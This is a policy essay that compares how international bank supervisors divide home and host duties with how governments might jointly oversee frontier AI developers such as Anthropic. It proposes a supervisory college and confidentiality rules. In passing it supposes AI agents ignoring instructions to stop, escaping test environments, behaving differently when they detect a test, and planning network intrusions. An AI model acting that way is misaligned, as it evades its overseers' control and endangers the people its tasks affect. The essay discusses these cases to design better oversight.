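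The Bank of England also withheld information about those loans when the Federal Reserve asked for it in the spring of 1990. The Senate investigators estimated that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. Around the same time, the Bank let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where investigators later struggled to access them.

It is hard to know what better supervision of BCCI would have achieved. The Treasury minister Anthony Nelson argued in a debate that savers would have lost money whenever the bank closed (Hansard, 1992). Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, would only speculate, but he thought firm action on BCCI's structure might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much sooner. The rule for a host country is to admit a foreign bank only if one authority is able and willing to supervise the whole group. A college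 of supervisors gives that authority more information, but BCCI's college could not replace such an authority.

#### The rules adopted after BCCI

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned this rule into four tests:

1. A home authority must capably supervise the whole group.
2. Both the home and host authorities must consent before a bank opens a foreign operation.
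3. The home authority must be able to gather information from that operation.
4. If any of these conditions is missing, the host authority may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The host authority is supposed to consider the home authority's legal powers, its past behaviour and how it works in practice. It can give credit to a home authority that is still acquiring the powers it needs. If the host admits a bank that fails the tests, it must itself supervise the local operation adequately. The two authorities can agree to divide the work differently from the Concordat, but if neither raises the matter, each is taken to have accepted the responsibilities the Concordat gives it. This rule would have made it harder for the authorities involved with BCCI to wait for each other.

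Legislators made some of this binding. A 1991 American law barred foreign banks unless a home authority supervised them on a consolidated basis. Senate investigators pointed out that a bank with a weak home authority could still qualify.

European law also limited a bank's choice of home country. Under a European Union directive (2000), regulators should refuse or withdraw a bank's licence if it had clearly chosen one country's legal system to evade the stricter rules of the country where it did most of its business. Since 1995 a bank has also had to keep its head office in the country where it is registered. The National Bank of Belgium's *Central administration in Belgium* defines the head office for this purpose as the place where managers take the essential decisions, even if most of the business happens elsewhere. By that definition, BCCI's head office would have been in London. The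 managers must also be available in Belgium often enough to answer the regulator's questions, in person if necessary.

### Icesave: a home authority that could not pay

The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had a home authority, but that did not protect its foreign savers. In October 2006 it began offering online savings accounts called Icesave through its London branch. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of the Icelandic parliament's inquiry, explains that Landsbanki used a branch instead of a subsidiary because British limits on large exposures would have made it harder for a subsidiary to send savers' money to the rest of the group.

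Because Icesave was part of a branch, Iceland's regulator was responsible for most of its supervision, and Iceland's deposit-guarantee fund covered the savings. The Concordat gave the FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, one major task, which was to supervise the branch's liquidity. The FSA had largely handed that task back to Iceland by granting a concession, valid until 2011, that left the parent bank to manage the branch's cash under Icelandic supervision.

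Icelandic officials didn't have a clear view either. The central bank had stopped collecting detailed figures on deposits in each branch. Its governors told the inquiry they realised only in 2008 that some Icesave money was going to Iceland, although Landsbanki's chief executive thought they should have known. By the end of June 2008, the London accounts held about £3.6 billion.

The FSA and Landsbanki discussed moving Icesave into a British subsidiary, but Landsbanki rejected the idea, according to Professional Adviser's *Iceland 'missed chance' to protect UK Icesave depositors*. Britain had few ways to require the move because the European "passport" allowed a bank licensed in one European Economic Area country to open branches in the others. The Dutch central bank faced the same problem when Icesave opened in Amsterdam in May 2008.

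Landsbanki collapsed that October, and Iceland's guarantee fund could not cover the foreign savers. British customers had £4.5 billion in Icesave, and Britain's compensation scheme and government repaid all of it, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. The Dutch authorities also compensated savers in the Netherlands. The British government froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under an anti-terrorism law.

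Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, moved its British savings accounts to a local subsidiary after British newspapers questioned whether Iceland could honour its guarantee. The subsidiary also failed in October 2008, but local incorporation gave Britain, the host country, better tools for dealing with the failure, including the power to transfer the subsidiary's online savings accounts to another bank.

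The lesson from Icesave is that a country likely to bear the cost of a failure needs some power over the local operation beforehand, and needs to use it.

### Danske Bank: a capable home authority looking elsewhere

Although Denmark was much better placed than Iceland to supervise a large bank, Danske Bank's Estonian branch became the centre of one of Europe's largest money-laundering scandals. Danske acquired the business in 2007 and turned it from a subsidiary into a branch in 2008. About €200 billion passed through the accounts of its non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm Danske hired to investigate, expected a significant part of these payments to be suspicious.

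Denmark's regulator supervised Danske Bank as a whole, including its management. In 2007, Russia's central bank warned the regulator about suspicious transactions in Danske's Estonian business, and the regulator passed the information to Danske. Estonia's regulator was responsible for checking that the Estonian branch obeyed anti-money-laundering rules. It criticised the branch after an inspection in 2007 and found serious breaches in 2014, but the executives who could fix the group's controls worked in Copenhagen, under Danish supervision.

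Danske's head office also had trouble seeing what was happening at the Estonian branch, because the branch used its own computer system and many customer records were in Estonian or Russian. In December 2013 an employee in Estonia warned executives about the customers, and Danske closed that part of the business over the next two years. When the scale of the scandal became public, the Danish and Estonian regulators disagreed openly about which of them had been responsible.

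Each regulator's reading of its own duties was defensible. Estonia's inspectors found problems in the branch, but these were partly caused by how the bank's head office in Copenhagen managed it. When home and host authorities divide the work by subject, their arrangement therefore needs to specify who acts when a local problem is traced to head office, and how soon. A host authority should also be able to find out whether the home authority has acted.

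### How host countries protect themselves now

Principle 13 of the Basel Committee's Core Principles, the basic standards for bank supervision, now covers relationships between home and host authorities. Under the version in force since April 2024, the two authorities share information and coordinate their work. The home authority sets up a supervisory college for any group with substantial foreign operations, and the host authority applies similar inspection and reporting rules to foreign and domestic banks. The home authority can visit local offices after telling the host authority.

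One criterion, especially relevant to Danske and BCCI, is that an authority should if possible consult another before taking action that relies on the other's information or would affect its work. Principle 12, on consolidated supervision, gives the home authority the power to make a bank close a foreign office that prevents effective supervision of the group.

Many host countries go further. New Zealand requires some foreign banks, including large ones that take deposits from the public, to set up a local company. Britain's regulator expects foreign banks with substantial retail deposits to do the same. The United States requires the largest foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American holding company with its own capital.

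These measures make it harder for a bank to use money held in one country to meet needs in another. They can also weaken a home authority's ability to manage a crisis across the group. Members of the European Economic Area generally can't impose them on each other's banks, and the euro area has instead given its largest banks a common supervisor.

### Which country is an AI developer's home?

The banking rules start by identifying a home authority. AI laws have no common test for doing so, so the four tests below are inferences, applied to Anthropic.

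| Test | Result for Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company is incorporated | Delaware, United States | A company can register somewhere convenient, as BCCI did |
| Where it trains its models | Mainly American data centres, many belonging to Amazon and Google | It can rent computers elsewhere for the next model |
| Where the weights and the computers running them are | The United States and cloud data centres in other countries | One model can be in several countries at once |
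| Where managers control its release | San Francisco | Managers can move, or hold the decisive meeting online |

For Anthropic, all four tests point wholly or partly to the United States, so the choice of test would make little difference today. It could matter for a company that registered in one country, trained its models in a second and had its executives in a third. Each government could then regard another as responsible, as happened with BCCI.

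The best main test for choosing a developer's home country seems to be where it decides whether to release its models, because the people who make that decision usually also decide how much testing and security a model gets. This closely resembles the European test for a bank's head office. Legislators could add the European requirement that the company be registered in the same country, and that its senior managers be available for questioning there. The countries where the company trains and stores its models would still need to inspect those data centres for the home authority.

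Under the test, Anthropic's home country is the United States, but neither the federal government nor California supervises frontier developers as a bank supervisor would. Under the 1992 standards, a host country would have to keep Anthropic out or supervise its local business alone. The EU has taken on part of that supervision, but few other countries have the powers or staff to do so.

A capable home authority, if one existed, could oversee a developer's security, its internal use of models and its testing before release. A host authority would monitor how local companies used the model and investigate local harm. The home authority would need access to all test results, the equivalent of consolidated supervision in finance, because the developer's own staff may not see them all if different teams or contractors run the tests.

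Suppose hospitals in Brazil and Japan each report that an AI agent has ignored instructions to stop. Either report alone might look like a local mistake. The home authority could compare them with the developer's tests and find a fault in the model. Given the Danske case, it would be sensible to require the home authority to answer each host authority within a fixed time, and to let the host restrict the model locally if it receives no answer. No AI agreement contains such a rule.

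### When the developer has no local office

A bank normally needs permission before it opens a branch, but an AI developer can offer a model over the internet in a hundred countries on the same day without opening an office in any of them. The host country then has no local records to inspect, no manager to question and perhaps no assets to seize if the developer ignores a fine. It can order internet providers to block the service, but some users will get around the block, and businesses that rely on the model will suffer.

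The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must check that the developer has prepared the required technical documentation, keep a copy, and provide information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaching the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

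The AI Office therefore has someone to contact, access to some documents and possibly a warning if the representative's relationship with the developer breaks down. This is much less than a bank branch would provide. The representative may be a small firm with no engineers and no access to the developer's logs, and it has no power over how the model behaves. The duty to appoint a representative also doesn't apply to many developers of free and open-source models, unless the Act classes their models as posing systemic risk.

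A host country that wanted more could borrow the subsidiary requirement from banking and make a large developer set up a local company that kept logs of local use, employed staff who could explain them, and could switch off the service in that country. Head office would still make the most important decisions about training and testing, so the local company would be most useful for investigating local harm. Developers might leave a small country rather than set one up. These are inferences from how host countries treat banks.

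### Open-weight models

The division of responsibility works worst for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer's home authority can't undo the release or even find all the copies. A bank's home authority, by contrast, can close a foreign branch years after it opens.

The home authority's main opportunity to prevent harm therefore comes before release. Under the 1992 standards, a bank needs the consent of both the home and host authorities to expand abroad. Because people can download model weights anywhere, the same rule would give every country a veto over their publication, which few governments would accept. A more realistic rule would require the home authority to send other countries its test results some weeks before a release, so they could object or prepare. This would still depend on the home government's cooperation.

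After release, the responsibility shifts to the host countries. They are then much like a host that admits a bank without a capable home authority and has to supervise it alone. They can, however, download the model and test it themselves. If a local hospital or cloud company runs a copy, the host authority can also inspect that organisation under domestic law, which may be easier than getting records from a developer abroad. It is much less likely to find an anonymous user who runs a copy at home.

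If someone in a third country removes a model's safeguards and publishes the new version, the original developer's home authority has no obvious responsibility for it. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act suggest treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so this test would miss some of the most dangerous changes.

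### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

When a model runs only on computers belonging to its developer or the developer's cloud partners, the home government can instead have too much power over other countries. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and access to them.

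Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, late that Friday (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The directive concerned foreign nationals, but all customers lost access (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government cited national security but did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

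The department later authorised access for certain trusted partners and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them) in the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). DW reported that Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day and that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

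For nearly three weeks, one government decided whether a hospital in Munich or a bank in Tokyo could use these models, and its order did not need any host country's consent. A bank supervisor following Principle 13 would have tried to consult its foreign counterparts before taking a step that affected their work so much. Export-control officials had no equivalent duty, and might have argued that advance notice would give people time to misuse the models.

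The order also shows how uneven American powers are. The federal government could within hours stop foreigners from using a model, which would help a host country if the model were causing harm everywhere. But it had no comparable power to get that country the records that would explain the harm.

A local subsidiary, the defence used in banking, would not have reliably protected host countries either. The controls applied to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so a European company running the models in a European data centre might also have needed an American licence. A host country worried about another sudden withdrawal could ask the American government to promise notice, but its hospitals and banks would be safer if they could switch to a model from a different home country.

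## Running a college of supervisors for one company

Home and host authorities each see only part of an international bank, and a supervisory college lets them compare what they know. BCCI's college achieved little, but after the 2008 financial crisis colleges became a standard part of supervising the largest banks.

No AI developer has a college of supervisors. The closest equivalent is an international network of government AI institutes, which compares testing methods but does not supervise any company.

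### How a bank's college works

The Basel Committee issued principles for colleges in 2010 and revised them in 2014. The current text, *Supervisory colleges* (2026), took effect as guidance in January. The Committee's programme for checking how countries apply its standards does not cover guidance, so supervisors have a lot of freedom in how they run a college.

The home authority sets up the college and chooses its members, after talking to host authorities and the bank where appropriate. It also sends out agendas and papers, keeps the contact list and records what members have agreed to do.

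When choosing members, the home authority considers how much a country matters to the bank and how much the bank matters to the country. These can differ widely, since a subsidiary with 1 per cent of a group's assets might hold a third of a small country's deposits. If the home authority leaves a host authority out, it should explain why when asked and consider keeping that authority informed in some other way.

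The Committee admits that members may share less as a college grows. A supervisor is likely to speak more frankly to a few colleagues it knows well than to a large group. Many home authorities therefore use two tiers. A core college contains the few supervisors responsible for the most important parts of the bank, and may have only two members. A universal college includes a wider group, though not always every host authority.

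Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), the core colleges of the largest banks were to meet in person at least once a year. The 2026 text also allows some members to join remotely. Members are supposed to stay in touch between meetings through calls, email and secure websites. At least one home authority sends its host authorities a quarterly newsletter.

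#### What members exchange

Members share their assessments of the bank's main risks, the main findings of internal and external auditors, and the results of stress tests, which estimate how much the bank would lose in a severe recession or similar shock. They also share their inspection plans. If a host authority knows that the home authority will examine the bank's computer security in May, it can ask to take part or cancel its own inspection.

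The core college gets the most detail. For example, the home authority might share the bank's plans for capital and cash only with core members, while the universal college discusses the bank's general risk profile. If the core college reaches a conclusion that affects a country outside the core group, the home authority should promptly tell that country's supervisor.

#### Joint work and messages to the bank

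Members can inspect a bank together or divide a subject among themselves. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) describes a college in which the home authority sent core members questions about how well the bank's internal auditors worked in each country. At the meeting, the bank's chief auditor gave a presentation and answered questions, and the supervisors then talked without the bank present. They left with a revised set of questions to discuss at the next meeting.

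Sharing the work does not relieve any member of its legal duties. If a host authority relies on another member's inspection and the inspection misses something, the host authority is still responsible for supervising the local bank.

Members should also agree on what to tell the bank, so that it does not receive conflicting demands. The home authority then speaks to head office, and each host authority speaks to local managers. One home authority passes on to the bank the concerns that supervisors raised in private and requires it to report how it has dealt with them.

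### Why only EU colleges make joint decisions

Most colleges do not make decisions. If the home authority thinks a bank is safe and a host authority disagrees, the college cannot settle the dispute, but the host can still use its own powers over the local subsidiary.

Colleges in the EU are different because the law requires supervisors to seek joint decisions on matters such as how much capital and cash a banking group needs. They also assess the group's plan for recovering from severe losses. The European Banking Authority (EBA) closely monitored 20 of these colleges in 2017. EU law also provides a way to resolve deadlocks. For instance, if supervisors cannot agree within six months on whether a group may use a particular risk model, the group's home authority decides.

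Supervisors from outside the European Economic Area can contribute to these discussions, but the decisions do not bind them. The 2015 report described joint decisions on capital and cash as "probably unrealistic" for countries without a common legal framework. The same would apply to a college of American, European and Asian AI authorities. Its members could agree on their concerns about a developer, but only an authority with powers under its own law could order the developer to do anything.

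### What the progress reports found

By March 2015, all but two of the world's most systemically important banks had colleges, and those two did little business abroad. The 2015 report drew on 13 presentations by supervisors about colleges they ran or attended. One bank had a core college with four host countries and no wider group, while another had a single college of 38 supervisors. Supervisors repeatedly described a trade-off between the size of a meeting and the depth of discussion.

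Some of the sharpest disagreements between home and host authorities were over membership, and few home authorities explained how they chose members. Some countries sent officials who were too junior to agree to anything or too senior to know the details. Others turned down invitations because attending cost too much. Members shared most of their information just before and after meetings, and much less during the rest of the year.

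Confidentiality agreements didn't always get supervisors to share information. One home authority had signed them but still gave its wider college mostly public information. Several host authorities told it they were learning very little, and it began to share more. The report also mentions rare cases in which supervisors withheld information despite signing a memorandum. The presenters attributed much of a college's success to personal trust and recommended sending the same people each time.

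The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) surveyed supervisors and found that they were sharing more information. Home authorities were more satisfied than host authorities, who often could not tell whether their views had changed the home authority's assessment. Most host authorities rated their own contribution to discussions of crisis planning as limited or non-existent. Supervisors also reported legal limits on sharing, too few staff, and delays when a request was unclear.

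Both reports rely mainly on supervisors' opinions of their own work, and neither compares banks that have colleges with similar banks that don't. The reports are therefore good evidence of how colleges go wrong but weak evidence that colleges prevent bank failures. The Basel Committee still lists the 2017 report as current.

### Colleges and routine sharing among securities regulators

Securities regulators use colleges less than bank supervisors do, and mostly for credit-rating agencies and clearing houses (firms that stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades). In 2021 IOSCO surveyed members that had taken part in colleges and received 25 responses, including five from central banks. The resulting review, *Lessons Learned from the Use of Global Supervisory Colleges* (2022), is useful for AI because it counts a country as a host even when the firm serves it without having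 an office there.

IOSCO suggests that a host authority joining a college should have legal authority over the firm's local operations or, in some cases, over its activities more generally. It should also be able and willing to share information and keep other members' information confidential. The rules for rating-agency colleges are stricter and require the firm to have a significant local branch or affiliate. The same requirement for AI developers would exclude many countries where people use a developer's models every day.

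Some regulators told IOSCO that they had not known a particular college existed. Others complained that fixed calendars made colleges slow to react to a crisis. IOSCO also worried about emerging markets, where a firm's local business may be vital to the economy but too small a part of the group for the local regulator to get a seat. It suggested a wider tier for regulators from these countries and for regulators of companies to which the firm outsources important work. In AI, the second group would include authorities that oversee cloud data centres.

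#### The Asia-Pacific memorandum

A college covers one company, whereas the Asia-Pacific securities regulators' supervisory memorandum covers routine questions about any firm they supervise. The memorandum had 12 signatories in October 2022, including regulators from Japan, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the Financial Services Agency's *FSA became a signatory to the IOSCO APRC (Asia-Pacific Regional Committee) Supervisory MMoU* (2022). Before a regulator can join, a regional committee checks that it has enough legal power to share information. Mondo Visione reports that Vietnam had become the fourteenth signatory by February 2025.

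APRC's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding for Supervisory Cooperation* is not legally binding. A regulator can use it to check whether a foreign firm applying for a licence is in good standing at home, or to ask about the firm's finances and any penalties. The regulator can also ask to visit the firm's foreign office, normally with 30 days' notice, and ask about contractors there. Regulators may share information without being asked.

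An authority can request information without suspecting a breach, as under other supervisory arrangements. If it later wants to use the information to bring a case, it must make a separate request, usually under the MMoU or EMMoU.

An AI version could cover the routine questions that an enforcement agreement leaves out. But the Asia-Pacific text allows authorities to refuse requests on national security grounds, a weakness much like the MMoU's.

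### A hypothetical college for Anthropic

The following hypothetical college is modeled on those for banks. It assumes that Congress has made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the home authority for Anthropic, with power to compel records and share them abroad. In reality, CAISI has no such powers, and none of the authorities below has agreed to take part.

| Authority | Tier | Reason to include it | What it lacks today |
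|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Core, as chair | Tests models for the US government | Power to compel information |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Core | Receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A general right to the records behind them |
| European Commission's AI Office | Core | Can demand documents and access to models | Power to do so for a foreign authority |
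| UK AI Security Institute | Core | Has long experience of testing frontier models | Power to compel information |
| South Korea's science ministry | Core | Can demand documents in some cases | Power to do so without a complaint or suspected breach |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Wider | Can test models in Japanese | Power to compel information |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Wider | Researches and tests advanced models | Power to compel information |
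| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Wider | Represents a country with a very large number of users | Power to compel information |
| Brazil's data-protection authority | Wider | Can investigate harm involving personal data | Authority over most other AI risks |

The core has five members, within the range of three to ten that the Basel Committee found in its case studies. CAISI and California would share the home country's role, much as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do when both attend a college for an American bank.

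The British institute would not meet IOSCO's membership test, because it has no legal authority over Anthropic. The college would lose one of its best testers without it, so the institute could join as a technical member until Parliament gave it that authority. Brazil could move into the core if its hospitals came to depend heavily on Anthropic's models, even if the hospitals brought the company little revenue.

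All nine authorities would need to agree on how to protect each other's information. A single agreement would be simplest, but colleges outside Europe had almost never reached one by 2015.

#### A year's work

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| January | Members send CAISI their main concerns and any reports of local harm. CAISI circulates a draft plan of inspections and tests. |
| February | Core members choose one subject for joint work, such as whether Anthropic can stop an agent from leaving a test environment. |
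| March | The core college meets for two days in San Francisco. CAISI briefs the wider college by video the next day. |
| April | CAISI sends Anthropic a letter that the core members have agreed, with a deadline for its reply. |
| May to July | Members carry out the joint tests. |
| September | The core college meets by video to discuss the results and Anthropic's reply. |
| October | The wider college meets online. Members report how people use the models in their countries and what has gone wrong. |
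| December | CAISI reviews the membership and tells each authority how its contributions changed the assessment of Anthropic. |

Anthropic's managers would attend only the middle of the March meeting, so the supervisors could agree on their questions beforehand and discuss the answers privately afterward. The December report would address host authorities' 2017 complaint that they didn't know whether anyone had used their work.

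A yearly cycle suits banks better than AI developers, which may release several important models in a year. CAISI should also convene the core members before each major release. Serious incidents would need separate, faster arrangements, like the crisis management groups for the largest banks.

#### Who sees which document

| Document | Core college | Wider college |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's assessment of Anthropic's main risks | Full text | Summary |
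| Plan of inspections and tests | Full text | Parts that affect members' own countries |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Scores, methods and most transcripts | Overall findings and recommended precautions |
| Code or instructions that could help an attacker | Only at CAISI's offices, for members who need them | Not shared |
| Plans for unreleased models | Expected abilities and release date | Notice shortly before release |
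| Summaries of risks from Anthropic's internal use of models | Full text | Main conclusions |
| Independent auditors' reports | Full findings | Main findings |
| Incident reports | Full text | Full text for affected countries, summary for others |
| Record of core meetings | Full text | Separate short briefing |
| Contact list | Full list | Full list |

Briefing the wider college separately is better than giving it the core group's minutes. Bank supervisors found that minutes could become less detailed when they were circulated, presumably because members knew more people would read them.

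The division between the core and the wider college would still leave some authorities dissatisfied. India might object to receiving only a summary of tests on a model that millions of Indians use. CAISI could give India more detail on tests in Indian languages without adding it to the core. But if every large country insisted on full membership, Anthropic and CAISI would have a strong reason to hold back their most sensitive material, and core members would receive little more than the wider college does.

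#### Several colleges at once

OpenAI, Google and other developers would need colleges too. The British institute could probably attend them all, but a small authority might have only two or three people who understood the papers. Holding several colleges' meetings in the same city in one week would save travel, and some bank supervisors already hold core and wider meetings back to back for this reason.

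Having a separate college for each company could also miss a danger that several companies share. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI use the same contractor to isolate their test agents, and the contractor's software has a flaw. Each college might see only a single minor incident. An official who sat in both could notice the connection, but could warn the other members only if the secrecy rules allowed it.

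### Approving a bank's model and testing an AI model

Colleges already review banks' statistical models together, although these are very different from frontier AI models. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how many borrowers will default, and so how much capital they need. Many supervisors require banks to get approval first, because a bank benefits from a model that makes its loans look safe.

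If a banking group uses the same model in several countries, the home and host authorities can divide the work of reviewing it. They agree on what the group must submit and who will check each part. The home authority may then draft an assessment for the college to discuss. Members later check that the group still meets the conditions.

An AI college could divide its testing in much the same way. The British institute might test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, while Korean and Japanese officials check whether its safeguards work in their languages. The developer would have to set up access only once instead of answering several overlapping requests. All this is an inference from how bank supervisors work.

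But bank supervisors have more influence, because a bank that needs their approval has a strong reason to answer their questions. American law does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The college's findings would only be advice to the developer unless a member, such as the European Commission, used its own powers.

Bank models are also easier to check against outcomes. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 similar loans will default in a year, the supervisor expects about 200 defaults. If 400 borrowers default in an ordinary year, the model is probably wrong.

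The most serious AI failures may be too rare to appear in a small number of tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. After 100 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures per million tasks. If five authorities each ran 100 tests and found no failures, their combined results would lower the limit to about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 failures per million.

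Pooling results is therefore one of the best reasons to test together, but it works only if the authorities run comparable tests that resemble real use. Repeating the same easy test five times would add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Speed also matters more for AI than for banking. EU supervisors have six months to agree on a bank's risk model, and an AI developer could replace a model in that time. An AI college would need to settle its methods in advance so that members could start testing as soon as they received access.

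### The network of AI institutes

Governments already have a forum for developing shared methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its ten founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

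The network has run several joint tests. In the first, members tried the same tasks on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. They later tested models' safeguards in ten languages. In another exercise, in 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

This resembles the early meetings of some bank colleges, where supervisors explained how they assessed risk before trying to compare conclusions. It is useful preparation because two institutes that get different scores need to know whether the model or the test caused the difference.

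The network does not follow one company through the year, and it cannot require a developer to provide logs, explain a decision or fix a problem. Its members can learn a lot from a public model without learning anything about what the developer is testing internally. Some members could use powers under their own laws, but joining the network gives them no new powers.

The American and British institutes have come closer to a college by jointly testing particular companies' models. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Two supervisors are enough for a core college under the Basel principles, but these institutes needed the companies' consent to test the models.

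## Keeping shared information confidential

Once Singapore's regulator has sent a Paris trader's account file to its French counterpart, it can't control who reads the file. If the file leaked, the bank that supplied it would blame Singapore's regulator for forcing it to do so, and other banks would resist the next request. Regulators therefore share compelled information only when they trust the recipient to protect it.

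Financial supervisors trust each other to keep shared information confidential because of promises in memoranda and secrecy laws in both countries. AI authorities could reuse most of these rules. But some AI secrets would do so much damage if they leaked that the home authority should never send them abroad. Other countries would then need different ways to check the home authority's work.

### What the recipient may do with the information

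The French regulator may use the Singaporean file for the purpose stated in its request and, under paragraph 10 of IOSCO's MMoU, for closely related purposes such as a civil case or criminal prosecution over the same conduct. Any other use requires Singapore's consent. The French regulator could therefore give the file to prosecutors in the insider-dealing case without asking Singapore, but would need consent to give it to tax inspectors looking into the trader's income.

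The permitted uses include public enforcement proceedings, so a shared file can lawfully be disclosed in open court. That is tolerable for bank statements but would be much less so for a transcript in which an AI model works out how to break into a hospital's network. This suggests that an AI agreement would probably have to require consent or a closed hearing before anyone used such material in court.

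Paragraph 11 makes the request and any discussions about it secret. Singapore may reveal that France has asked for help only if it can't carry out the request otherwise, and only after consulting France. This protects the investigation and anyone who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

If a French court orders the regulator to hand over the file, the regulator must tell Singapore before it complies and claim any legal exemption that might apply. Bank supervisors promise slightly more. Under the ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), if the authority that supplied the information opposes a demand for it, the recipient should take reasonable steps to resist, for example by going to court or by warning that disclosure could harm future exchanges.

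Because these duties continue after a regulator leaves the MMoU, it can't collect files for years, resign and then publish them.

Before giving a foreign file to a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA, the American brokers' body, a regulator must make sure that the organisation will keep the file secret and won't use it for competitive advantage. The AI standards body that Google proposed, with industry representatives on its board, could have trouble meeting this condition. If it received a French developer's test results, that developer's American rivals might be on the board.

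### Legal gateways and equivalent secrecy laws

In Britain, a financial regulator's employee who discloses confidential information without legal permission can go to prison for up to two years. A legal gateway is an exception to this kind of ban. It names the recipients, and it usually also limits the purpose of sharing and sets conditions. Gateways allow regulators to share information but rarely require them to.

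The recipient needs its own legal gateway to pass the information to anyone else, and most memoranda also require the original sender's consent. The ECB and the DFS gave some of this consent in advance. Each may pass the other's information to listed bank supervisors that need it for their own supervision, and each reports monthly on what it has passed on. A similar list would suit an AI college in which federal and Californian authorities shared the home country's role.

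#### How bank supervisors compare secrecy laws

A supervisor from outside the EU can join an EU college only if all the EU authorities involved consider its secrecy rules equivalent to their own. The EBA assesses foreign rules to help them decide. The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) tests four points:

- whether the law recognises a category of confidential information
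- whether it binds the authority's staff to secrecy
- whether it limits how the authority may use the information
- whether it limits who else may receive it.

The EBA lists the legal basis for each answer and the penalties for breaches. For Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, the evidence also includes its code of conduct and employment contracts. New York's DFS passed the assessment in 2020. In *US regulator joins list of non-EU supervisors with equivalent confidentiality regimes* (2020), De Brauw expected that supervisory colleges for EU banks with business in New York might expand as a result. Similarly, the IAIS, the world body for insurance supervisors, assesses a regulator's secrecy rules before letting it sign a multilateral memorandum, which now has more than 90 signatories.

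An authority bound by good secrecy laws may still fail to keep a secret, so the Basel Committee also tells supervisors to consider a counterpart's reliability, meaning its ability in practice to protect information, given its record and the credibility of its country's courts and politics. This second test would matter much more for AI. In December 2025 the EBA (2025) announced that it considered the secrecy rules of several more authorities equivalent, including some in Australia, Britain and China. That judgment may be sound for bank supervision, but few American officials would conclude from it that a Chinese authority should hold a list of an American model's weaknesses.

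An AI version could add a practical test in which specialists from other member authorities try to break into the applicant's computers. An applicant with poor computer security would fail, even if its laws were excellent.

#### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the EU has not found adequate. Investigation files contain names and account numbers, so European securities regulators risked breaking the law when they answered foreign requests. IOSCO and the EU's securities authority negotiated the 2019 arrangement to solve this problem. Regulators that sign it promise to limit how they use personal data, how long they keep it and who else sees it. They also give people ways to correct their data or complain.

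The EBA's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Information Exchange* with the DFS takes the simpler approach of excluding all personal data. That could work for the results of AI safety tests, but not for the logs in the São Paulo case, which may contain patients' records. The home authority could replace each patient's name with a code before sending the logs. Brazil would then see how many records the agent had copied, and could ask for particular names if it needed them.

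### Whether AI laws allow reports to go abroad

| Law | Information covered | Permitted recipients | Is a foreign regulator a lawful recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Confidential information that the Commission or member states hold under the Act | Regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement | Yes, on that condition |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and certain whistleblower reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | No |
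| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | "Other governmental entities" | Unclear |

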